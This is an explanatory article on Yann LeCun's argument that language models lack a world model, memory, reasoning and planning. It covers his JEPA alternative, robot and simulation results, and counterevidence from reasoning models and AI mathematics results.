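# Yann LeCun's claim that language models lack a world model, memory, reasoning and planning

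## What LeCun says language models lack

Since early 2023, Yann LeCun has argued that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will not lead to human-level AI because they lack four abilities that people and many animals have: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. In the late 1980s he built the convolutional neural network, which phone cameras and medical scanners still use. He later spent twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*) before leaving to start AMI Labs, which he now chairs.

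LeCun makes three claims that need different evidence. He says that current LLMs lack a world model, memory, reasoning and planning, that larger networks and more data will not supply them, and, in his strongest statements, that no system built on an LLM can have them. A current model's failure on a test is evidence only for the first claim. If a larger model of the same kind passed the test, that would be evidence against the second. If an LLM passed it with added parts, such as a search program or a memory store, that would be evidence against the third.

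### How a language model produces text

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict each token from the tokens before it. At every position, the network gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, by minimising the sum of −log p for those tokens over the whole text.

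The model writes by running the same prediction in a loop. After "The glass fell off the table and", it might give "broke" a probability of 0.5 and "shattered" 0.2, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Engineers call this loop autoregressive because each output becomes part of the next input. Most developers train the model further, using people's ratings of its answers or, for programs and proofs, software checks.

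LeCun's criticism draws on three features of this process. The parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so in a conversation the model has only those parameters and its input text to work with. The network also does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question is. Finally, the method depends on a finite vocabulary, because the network has to assign a probability to every possible next word. Nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of a video.

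### The four abilities

LeCun gave the best-known version of his list in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. In the podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he names "four essential characteristics" of intelligent beings and says that LLMs "can do none of those" or can do them only "in a very primitive way". Because of that qualification, showing that a model can plan a little does not refute his claim.

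For LeCun, understanding the physical world means having a world model. He defines this as a predictor that takes the state of the world at time t and a possible action, and gives the state at time t + 1. The state needs to include only what matters for choosing the action. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), his published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he distinguishes this causal model from one that only forecasts how things unfold by themselves, as an astronomer forecasts the motion of the planets. A system could correctly explain why glasses break and still lack a world model in this sense, if it could not predict what would happen when it pushed one.

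LeCun gives persistent memory the least attention of the four. He described it to Fridman as the ability to remember and retrieve things. In the slides for a Harvard lecture the same month, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he asked for "large-scale associative memories", meaning stores that return an item when given something related to it. An LLM's parameters hold a great deal of knowledge from training, but on this account it lacks a way to retain new information afterwards.

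LeCun uses "reasoning" to mean search. A classical problem-solving program has one component that proposes answers and another that checks them, for example by testing whether a route between two cities is the shortest. It can keep going until an answer passes, so it does more work on hard problems than on easy ones. He told Manyika that an LLM on its own just produces the next token, without any such search. According to notes by bitdribble (2023), *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern*, he said at Northeastern University in May 2023 that LLMs work like what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, which is fast, automatic thought, and lack the deliberate thought of System 2.

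Planning is the same search applied to actions. The planner sets a target state, uses the world model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, and picks a sequence that reaches the target. LeCun usually adds that planning should be hierarchical. For example, to get from his New York office to Paris he must get to an airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires going down to the street. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell sees little novelty in LeCun's call for world models but agrees that planning should be hierarchical. He illustrated the need for hierarchy in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* by telling Brodsky to imagine planning a holiday as a sequence of 800 million muscle activations.

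By these definitions, reasoning and planning both depend on the world model. LeCun argued in an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that LLMs cannot search for an answer because they have no model to search through. The definitions also explain some of the disagreement about his claim. A critic who judges reasoning by its results, such as a correct proof, can accept everything LeCun believes about how LLMs work and still conclude that they reason.

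LeCun's favourite evidence comes from animals and children. A house cat can get to the top of a high cupboard by bouncing off a wall and the furniture. A ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher the first time someone asks. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while companies with billions of hours of recorded driving have not built a car that can drive itself everywhere. LeCun used all three examples in September 2026 in a keynote at the European Conference on Computer Vision, which the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone) published as *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. He treats them as cases of Moravec's paradox, described by the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988, that things any animal does without effort are hard for computers even though chess and integrals are easy for them.

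The examples are indirect evidence about LLMs. Driving software is not a chatbot, and a chatbot without arms cannot clear a table, however much it understands. LeCun has an answer to part of this. He said in the same keynote that engineers can now build robots physically capable of the cat's jump but cannot make them clever enough to do it unaided. The teenager has also spent 17 years watching things move. That helps LeCun's case, since it suggests that 20 hours are enough only because most of the learning happened earlier.

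### How the wording changed

LeCun called the LLM "an off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI in a post on X on 4 February 2023, before he listed what LLMs lack. By July he had most of the list. In his slides for a talk at MIT, also titled *Objective-Driven AI* (2023), he called for systems that can "learn, remember, reason, plan". But he mentioned memory only as a goal for future machines. In his summary of LLMs' faults, he wrote that they have no common sense and cannot plan their answers. He repeated this in his slides for a January 2024 lecture at the University of Washington, and by his Harvard lecture on 28 March he had added "no memory".

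In May 2024 he gave the list to the *Financial Times* without the qualifier "very primitive way". He said LLMs "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term" and cannot plan "hierarchically", as quoted by The Decoder in *Meta's LeCun says students interested in next-gen AI shouldn't bother with LLMs*. The claim about reasoning is stronger than what he had told Fridman, but "hierarchically" weakens the claim about planning, because a model that can make a short, single-level plan no longer contradicts it. He kept the word at a summit in Paris in February 2025, where, The American Bazaar reported, he named the same four traits. He also presented them there as design goals for what Meta called advanced machine intelligence, in a passage that Language Log transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*.

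The larger change is in what LeCun says LLMs do well. At MIT in 2023 and at Harvard in 2024, he listed "reasoning, planning, math" among the things they are not good for, along with using tools such as search engines and calculators. He already said then that they help with writing code. After founding AMI Labs, he told Gamble that they work very well for both coding and mathematics, because in those fields manipulating symbols is "the substrate of reasoning". At the September 2026 keynote, he acknowledged that AI writes code, passes the bar exam and wins mathematical olympiads. He also acknowledged that it has a very basic sort of common sense, whereas he had written "no common sense" on his 2024 slides.

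He now emphasizes continuous, high-dimensional and noisy data, such as video and sensor readings. In Seoul in October 2026, he attributed the success in code and mathematics to their predictable sequences and said that most information in the real world is much harder to predict, according to IT之家 (ITHome), in *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He had already remarked in the MIT slides that generative prediction works only for text and other discrete data. But if mathematical reasoning consists of manipulating symbols, then a model that does this well is reasoning in mathematics, and "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term" was too strong. LeCun can still hold that LLMs do not reason about the physical world, which is a narrower claim than the one he made in 2024.

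### Which statements make which claim

LeCun was describing present models in his statements to Fridman and the *Financial Times*. He was also describing them when he said, in a talk that Columbia Engineering reported, that existing systems understand the world less well than a house cat does.

LeCun ended the MIT talk by saying that scaling up autoregressive LLMs "will not take us there". In an October 2023 post on X, he wrote that "making them bigger and training them on more data" would not fix their limits in reasoning and planning. On 29 October 2026, he and Randall Balestriero posted a study online meant to support the general point. Cadot (2026) writes in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…* that they report that a small model with well-chosen training data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. This is evidence that size alone does not determine how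 well a network represents the world, but it does not show whether the LLM would improve if it grew.

He often makes a narrower claim, that training on text alone will never reach human level. He made it in Paris, at a Seoul symposium covered by The Financial News (2025), and in November 2026. It does not cover models that also learn from images and video, so he needs other arguments for those. Two of his remarks about them concern results so far. He told Fridman that the usual ways of attaching vision to an LLM were "hacks" and that the results did not understand intuitive physics, "at least not at the moment". He told Manyika that cutting video into word-like pieces and predicting the next ones does not work that well.

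LeCun's slogans dismiss systems built around an LLM more sweepingly than his designs do. He wrote "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" on the MIT slides, and PPC Land found the same sentence in his slides for a New York University seminar in September 2025. He argues that small errors multiply over a long answer, and he calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". OODAloop quotes him calling the LLM "a distraction, a dead end". Yet the MIT slides also include a dialogue system in which a planner chooses the content of an answer and an LLM puts it into words. More recently he told Gamble that language "will serve as an interface to a system that thinks". He evidently accepts that a system containing an LLM could plan, as long as another part does the planning.

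In his conversation with Manyika, however, LeCun says that some systems do reason by search, in which an LLM produces many candidate answers and a second network picks the best. He calls the search very primitive and says these systems are "no longer pure LLMs". That is a fair description of their parts. But if every successful addition turns an LLM into something else, no success can count against his claim about LLMs, so anyone who wants to test it has to define "LLM" first.

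### The data comparison

LeCun's main argument that text is not enough is based on a 2024 calculation in which he compared the text used to train an LLM with what a child sees by the age of four. A typical LLM was trained on 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, for a total of 20 megabytes a second. Over 16,000 hours that comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times the amount of data in the text.

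By February 2025 LeCun had dropped the factor of 50. In Paris he said that the child had seen as much data as the biggest LLM, and he has used that version since. The late-2026 figures below come from the September keynote that 雷峰网 published and a November interview that IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

| | March 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 10¹³ | 2–3 × 10¹³ |
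| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Text, in bytes | 2 × 10¹³ | 6–9 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per second per nerve fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Rate for both eyes | 20 MB per second | 2 MB per second |
| Seen in 16,000 waking hours, in bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ |
| Child's data divided by text | about 58 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

LeCun rounds both later totals to 10¹⁴ bytes. (The published version of the September keynote lists 60,000 waking hours for the child, but four years contain only about 35,000 hours, and his total matches the usual figure of 16,000.) Most of the change comes from his assuming that a nerve fibre carries a tenth as much data as before. The rest comes from larger training sets and from counting three bytes per token instead of two.

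LeCun's conclusion is the same as before, but the calculation no longer supports it in the same way. In 2024 he could argue that text is a small amount of data compared with what a child sees. If the amounts are about equal, volume cannot explain why a child learns to handle objects and an LLM does not, so the argument has to rest on what the data contain. Developers who rely on public text still cannot make the training set many times larger, because by his estimate 20 to 30 trillion tokens is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet, while a child continues to take in new visual data.

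Fridman raised a more basic objection in 2024, when the ratio still stood at 50. He suggested that language is already compressed and may hold far more knowledge per byte than vision does. He has a point about bytes as a unit, since two glances at the same room a moment apart send the brain nearly the same bytes twice. By LeCun's account, infants take about nine months to grasp that unsupported objects fall. At 2 megabytes a second, they could take in some 2 × 10¹³ bytes of vision in that time, while the sentence "unsupported objects fall" takes up 24 bytes. LeCun also accepts that blind children learn through touch, which the calculation leaves out, so intelligence cannot require a large flow of visual data.

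LeCun replied that intelligence "cannot appear without some grounding in some reality", and that language is only an approximate record of what people perceive and of the mental models they use. He did not defend the byte count. Later in the interview, he said that imagining a water bottle turned by 90 degrees has nothing to do with words. The argument about grounding is better than the byte count, because a person can know the sentence about falling objects and still be unable to catch a glass. It is also harder to settle. When asked whether a world model could come from predicting words, LeCun was more cautious than in his slogans and answered "most probably no".

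Philosophers disagree about grounding as well. In March 2023 the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a debate on whether AI systems need it in order to think, mean or understand. LeCun argued that they do, and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that they do not. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) holds that a being with no senses could in principle think, though with significant limits on what it could think about. This is close to LeCun's view by 2026, that models succeed in code and mathematics but fall short on physical things. LeCun also told Fridman that the grounding need not be physical and that a simulated environment could provide it. He did not say how rich that environment would have to be, or whether a model that runs programs and receives the results already has a little grounding.

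## LeCun's alternative: learning a model of the physical world and planning with it

LeCun's case for a different design starts with video. In 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he and his colleagues at Meta had spent about ten years training networks to predict the next frames of a video, the way an LLM predicts the next token, and had failed. An LLM gives a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 tokens, but a network can't do this for every possible video frame, because even at 256 by 256 pixels the number of possible colour frames has more than 470,000 digits.

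The number of possible paragraphs is also astronomical, but an LLM can still write one by choosing one token at a time. Most video generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears. The count alone therefore does not settle the matter. LeCun's better argument is about which details are worth predicting. When a camera pans across a room, a viewer can expect more wall and perhaps a lamp, but cannot know what the next painting shows or how the carpet is woven. If training scores a network on every pixel, such details make up much of its error. LeCun said his group had tried giving the network an extra input to stand for the missing information, and called the result "a complete failure". Networks trained to fill in missing parts of images also produced worse features for recognising objects than the same networks trained on labelled pictures.

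### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) as a way to leave those details out. For example, given a short clip of a glass sliding towards the edge of a table and the clip that follows it, one encoder turns the first clip into a list of numbers, called its representation, and another encoder does the same for the second. A predictor then estimates the second list from the first. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual lists. The system does not generate the second clip itself, so the encoders can leave out the carpet if it does not help the prediction. To build a world model in LeCun's sense, engineers also give the predictor an action, such as a push.

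In Meta AI's outline, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (February 2022), the predictor can also take a variable representing anything the first clip doesn't determine, such as whether an approaching car will stop at a junction. Changing the variable's value produces a range of possible futures.

The network can reach zero error in this training without learning anything useful. If both encoders output all zeros for every clip, the predictor can output zeros too. Researchers call this collapse. An LLM avoids it because its target, the next token in a real text, is fixed in advance, whereas a JEPA produces its own targets. One remedy is to train the network to push apart the representations of mismatched clips, but this becomes impractical when the representations are long. Meta's outline favoured a regulariser, an extra penalty on constant output. Its example, VICReg,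 requires each number in the representation to vary across the training examples and discourages the numbers from duplicating one another.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, reduced the whole training objective to two terms:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Here zₜ₊₁ is the representation of the next camera frame, a list of 192 numbers, and ẑₜ₊₁ is the predictor's estimate of it from the current frame and the action. The first term adds up the squared differences between the two lists. If the lists had only two numbers each, with (0.2, 0.5) predicted and (0.1, 0.7) actual, the term would be 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

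The second term prevents collapse. Z is the set of representations from a batch of training frames. SIGReg treats them as a cloud of points and measures how far it departs from a bell-shaped cloud that is equally wide in every direction. It projects the points onto 1,024 random lines, applies a standard statistical test for a bell curve to each line and averages the results. A theorem of Cramér and Wold implies that a cloud that passes on every possible line has the right shape as a whole. A collapsed network fails the test badly because it puts all its points in one place. The weight λ, normally 0.1, sets the strength of this penalty and is the only setting in the objective that needs tuning, compared with six in the closest earlier method.

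### Objective-driven AI

A JEPA only makes predictions. LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, described the rest of the system that would use them. The full system has six modules, each related to one or more of the four abilities he says LLMs lack.

| Module | What it does | Ability it should supply |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the present state of the world from sensors | Understanding the physical world |
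| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what actions would lead to | Understanding the physical world, and through it reasoning and planning |
| Cost | Gives each predicted state a score, where lower is better | Reasoning and planning |
| Actor | Searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost | Reasoning and planning |
| Short-term memory | Stores present and predicted states with their costs | Memory |
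| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to the task | Reasoning and planning on varied tasks |

LeCun later named the design objective-driven AI, because the system acts by minimising explicit objectives. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the result, and the cost module scores that result. The software can calculate how a small change to each action would change the score, so the actor can improve the sequence step by step. The system then carries out the first action, takes in new observations and makes a new plan. Control engineers have used this loop since the 1970s under the name model predictive control. LeCun's addition is to learn the model from raw sensory data. The cost module has a fixed part, which can include a penalty for damage, and a trainable part, which forecasts future costs. LeCun has since proposed adding guardrail objectives, which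 would penalise unsafe outcomes.

For long tasks, LeCun wants to stack several JEPAs, with the higher ones predicting further ahead in less detail. In his example of a trip from New York to Paris, the top level might represent little more than his location and search for a plan that minimizes his distance from Paris. Each intermediate state in that plan, such as being at the airport, becomes the goal for the level below, and so on down to the muscles that lift him from his chair. The upper level does not need details he cannot know in his office, such as which taxi will stop for him.

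Memory is the least developed part of the plan. LeCun says that LLMs lack persistent memory, but the module he proposes is a short-term one, and Meta's outline left open how the system would use this module and how to train the configurator. The JEPA systems below have no configurator and keep only a few recent frames in memory. Their parameters also stay fixed while they plan, as an LLM's do during a conversation. These systems' results are therefore evidence about world models and planning, but not about whether the design would solve the memory problem.

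### Results on robots and in simulation

The first large test was V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding patches and predicting their representations. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely, together with the arm's movements. They tested it on arms of the same type in two laboratories that were not in the training data.

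The robot received a photograph of the goal. Its planner generated random movements, predicted the outcome of each, and kept the ones whose predicted representation was closest to that of the photograph. It repeated this with variations on the best candidates, then carried out the first movement. The researchers compared this method with Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations, and with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator that they adapted for the same kind of planning. They ran ten trials per task in each laboratory, but tested Cosmos in only one.

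| Task | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% | – | – |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% | – | – |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

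V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to plan each action, while Cosmos took about 4 minutes on the same graphics card, even though V-JEPA 2 evaluated ten times as many candidates. V-JEPA 2 was therefore about 150 times faster per candidate, which supports LeCun's view that generating pixels is a wasteful way to plan. However, the comparison puts Cosmos at a disadvantage because, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported using it to control a robot before.

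People also helped V-JEPA 2 with the pick-and-place tasks by supplying two intermediate photographs, one of the robot holding the object and one of the object near its destination, so the robot did not have to find those steps itself. They also tried different camera positions by hand until one worked. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that errors build up over long plans because the predictor uses its own predictions as inputs. LeCun makes the same objection to autoregressive LLMs. A robot can limit these errors by looking again after every movement, but so can any system that gets feedback from its surroundings.

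LeWorldModel, released in March 2026, is a small JEPA with 15 million parameters that trains on one graphics card in a few hours. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model built on a large pretrained image encoder. Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks. It did better than DINO-WM at pushing a T-shaped block into place and at moving a two-jointed arm to a target, and slightly worse at moving a cube. On the simplest task, moving between two rooms, it did worse than both of the other JEPAs tested, possibly because the bell-shaped distribution that SIGReg imposes does not suit such a simple world. The model's prediction error jumped when an object teleported but did not rise significantly when an object changed colour, so it had learned something about how objects move. It still plans only a short way ahead and needs recordings with the actions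 labelled.

Longer plans have required the hierarchy LeCun proposed. In April 2026, researchers at Meta and three academic institutions added a second, slower world model to V-JEPA 2's planner and gave the robot only a photograph of the finished task. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that success at picking up and placing a cup rose from 0% to 70%, and with a box from 0% to 60%, over 50 trials each. This is the strongest result for hierarchical JEPA planning on a real robot. But the slower model learned from clips of at most four seconds, so it is still far from planning something as long as a trip to Paris.

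In October, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, gave each level its own representation, as LeCun had suggested in 2022. In a simulated maze, a four-legged "ant" reached its goal in 73% of trials with three levels, against 18% with one, and used less computation. The higher levels kept the ant's position and lost the details of its legs, the kind of abstraction LeCun had predicted. On object-handling tasks, the levels differed little in what they kept. For real robots, the researchers only compared planned movements with recordings of human operators, and they name tests on a physical robot as the next step.

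The same study exposed a weakness in keeping whatever is predictable. In robot videos recorded in different rooms, the room is the easiest thing to predict because it stays still throughout each recording. The network kept the background and discarded the arm, and its planning score fell to zero. The researchers fixed this by also training the network to identify which action connected two successive frames. A JEPA therefore does not find the relevant details by prediction alone, at least in varied scenes.

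Other attempts at long plans have had mixed results. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that adding a slower level to a finished LeWorldModel was not enough to improve long-range control. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) did better by training a JEPA to propose promising actions as well as predict their results. It succeeded on 46.2% of long simulated tasks, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel. In *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues at Delft University of Technology (2026) had a JEPA predict the outcome of whole skills, such as stacking one block on another. With hand-written rules about which skills were possible, it solved over 90% of simulated tasks that took up to six skills. On longer tasks the search failed before the world model did, so good prediction alone is not enough for good planning. In *Value-Guided Action Planning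 with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, similarly write that JEPA's support for effective planning "remains limited".

AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion to develop this approach, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Its public evidence so far is research such as H-JEPA, which LeCun and others at the company co-wrote. In September 2026, Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The company has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

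### What language models and video generators have learned

LLMs have learned some of what LeCun said they could not. In an earlier interview with Fridman, in January 2022, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. The object obviously moves too, but he believed that no text explained this and said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023, GPT-4 could correctly say what happens to the object. LeCun was therefore wrong that LLMs would never learn this fact, even when scaled up, although a correct answer in words does not show that a model could guide a hand pushing the table.

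Some networks trained on sequences of symbols also form internal models of what the symbols describe. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They could read the pieces' positions from its internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found that a simple formula could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the internal numbers of Meta's LLM Llama 2.

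Such models can be badly incomplete. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always gave legal turns, but the map implied by their routes contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. This supports LeCun's suspicion that a network can predict well with a poor model of the world. But a network trained on random routes instead of efficient ones handled detours much better, so the failure was partly due to the training data and not to next-token prediction itself.

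Tests with video have favoured LeCun more clearly. Garrido and colleagues (2025), a group that included him, showed models videos in which objects behaved either normally or impossibly, for example by vanishing behind a screen. An earlier version of V-JEPA distinguished the two kinds of video well, while models that predicted pixels and LLMs that could process video scored close to chance. In June 2025 Meta released a harder test, IntPhys 2, on which most models performed at chance and people were nearly perfect. The LLMs in these studies are now well over a year old, so their scores are poor evidence about current LLMs.

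Researchers can also combine the two approaches. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to an LLM and scored 84% on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos. This was the best result for a model of its size. LeCun could fairly credit the encoder for much of that, but the result still counts against his most sweeping statements, since the system that answered the questions was built on an LLM.

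In robotics, the main rivals to JEPA planners are vision-language-action models, which usually start from a network trained on images and text and learn to output movements. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* compared a JEPA planner with two of these models from the company Physical Intelligence. The better one, π0.5, placed the cup in 68% of trials and the box in 36%, against 70% and 60% for the JEPA planner. The conditions differed because π0.5 received written instructions and the JEPA planner received a photograph, but the JEPA planner had learned from about 1/77 as much data. This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that his approach learns more efficiently, but π0.5 nearly matched the JEPA planner on the cup, so the results do not show that a language-based system cannot control a robot.

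Video generators have improved too. In September 2026, World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced a model that generates up to a minute of video from still images while keeping the scene consistent in three dimensions, and can help turn real places into simulations for training robots. LeCun had already argued in February 2024, after OpenAI presented its video generator Sora, that such a system succeeds if it produces one plausible video, whereas a world model must predict what follows from a particular action. A video of a falling glass is equally convincing whether the glass breaks or bounces, but a robot holding a glass must predict what that glass will do if it lets go. At a machine-learning conference in July 2026, AMI Labs' Pascale Fung similarly claimed that JEPA has a structural advantage over generative world models, as reported in 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*.

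Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 works on world models in *From Generation to Simulation* and found faults of the kind LeCun's argument predicts. Generated objects disappeared without cause, and identical actions had different results at different times. Only 6 of the 163 systems they examined let a user look up an object's state while the simulation runs, though they found this gap in every approach, including JEPA.

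LeCun's reply is strongest against generators that only make videos, but engineers now also train some video generators to control robots. Fu and colleagues describe DreamZero, which predicts future video and robot actions together, and Fast-WAM, which learns from video prediction but does not generate future frames when it acts. Generating frames made Cosmos so slow, so V-JEPA 2's large advantage over Cosmos in planning time may not hold against systems like Fast-WAM.

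## The rebuttal from reasoning models, agents and memory systems

LeCun's case is stronger for robots and video than for text. When he made his list in early 2024, a typical chatbot started answering immediately and kept nothing from a conversation after it ended. Since then, developers have trained LLMs to work through problems at length and given them tools and stored notes. These changes are relevant to reasoning, planning and memory, the abilities on his list that do not obviously require a body.

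### Reasoning and computation per token

A network with N parameters does roughly 2N arithmetic operations for each token, so an answer of n tokens takes about 2Nn operations, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. LeCun argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that this fixed computation per token shows that an LLM's reasoning is "very, very primitive", since people spend longer on harder problems. He wrote in his Harvard slides that a constant number of steps between input and output means "weak representational power".

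The usual reply is that the number of tokens a model generates can vary. A model that must answer 23 × 47 immediately has to do all the work in a few passes through the network. If it first writes 23 × 40 = 920 and 23 × 7 = 161, later passes only need to add those results. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of it before a ten-token answer does about a thousand times as much computation as one that answers directly.

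Without intermediate tokens, a transformer, the type of network in nearly all LLMs, can solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that if the number of intermediate tokens can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. So LeCun was right about the limits of a single pass, but they do not apply to a model that can write as many intermediate tokens as it needs. The theorem establishes only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.

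Reinforcement learning has turned out to be a good way to find them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, an LLM it had trained on problems with checkable answers but no worked solutions to imitate. The model wrote several attempts at each problem, software checked the results, and training made the tokens in the better attempts more probable. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

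The programmer who blogs as antirez pointed out that DeepSeek's R1 models still predict one token at a time, with no symbolic reasoning module. LeCun calls systems that pick the best of many candidate answers "no longer pure LLMs", but R1-Zero needs no second network to choose its answer, so he cannot dismiss its results on those grounds.

### A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles such as colouring a map with k colours when each border has a rule by which the colour of one region determines the colour of its neighbour. It is easy to tell whether all the rules can be satisfied at once, by colouring one region and following the rules from there. The conjecture states that, with enough colours, it is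 NP-hard to tell maps where nearly all the rules can be satisfied together from maps where almost none can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) says more loosely that the problem can be extremely hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a recursive construction. Such a code is a redundant way of writing information that lets a checker test it by reading only a few symbols. The new code differed from the two she named from earlier work and from the one she had expected to succeed. She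 also found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI model to extract its main claims. OpenAI supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

LeCun had told Fridman that an LLM "retrieves" its answer rather than really thinking about it, but a model cannot retrieve a construction that nobody had made before. He also told Gamble that the mark of intelligence is the ability to handle new problems without having trained on them, and an open conjecture is a clear example of a new problem. He could answer that the model had trained on many other proofs, but the mathematicians trying to prove the conjecture had also studied many.

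The rest of the release gives a fairer idea of how reliable the model is. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. It made progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9%, fully solving 63% of those and settling special cases of another 27%. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, so people did little to steer the work.

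### LeCun's answers on reasoning

One of LeCun's replies is that LLMs search for answers inefficiently. He told Fridman that they generate many sequences of tokens and keep the best, which he called "incredibly wasteful". He would instead train a network to take a question and a proposed answer and output a single number, which is zero for a good answer and higher for a worse one. The system would start with a rough representation of an answer, repeatedly make small changes calculated to lower the number, and only then turn the result into words. He later described chain of thought to Gamble as "a very, very inefficient way" of getting LLMs to approach reasoning.

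He may be right about the waste, but an inefficient method can still work. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computation behind the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this amounts to 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. The JEPA systems in the previous section plan movements, not proofs, so their results do not show whether optimising a representation would take less computation for mathematics.

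LeCun's other answer is to treat mathematics and code as exceptions, where manipulating symbols is enough. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, takes seriously the similar possibility that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. But this answer needs an independent way to tell where manipulating symbols is enough, or LeCun could call each new success another exception.

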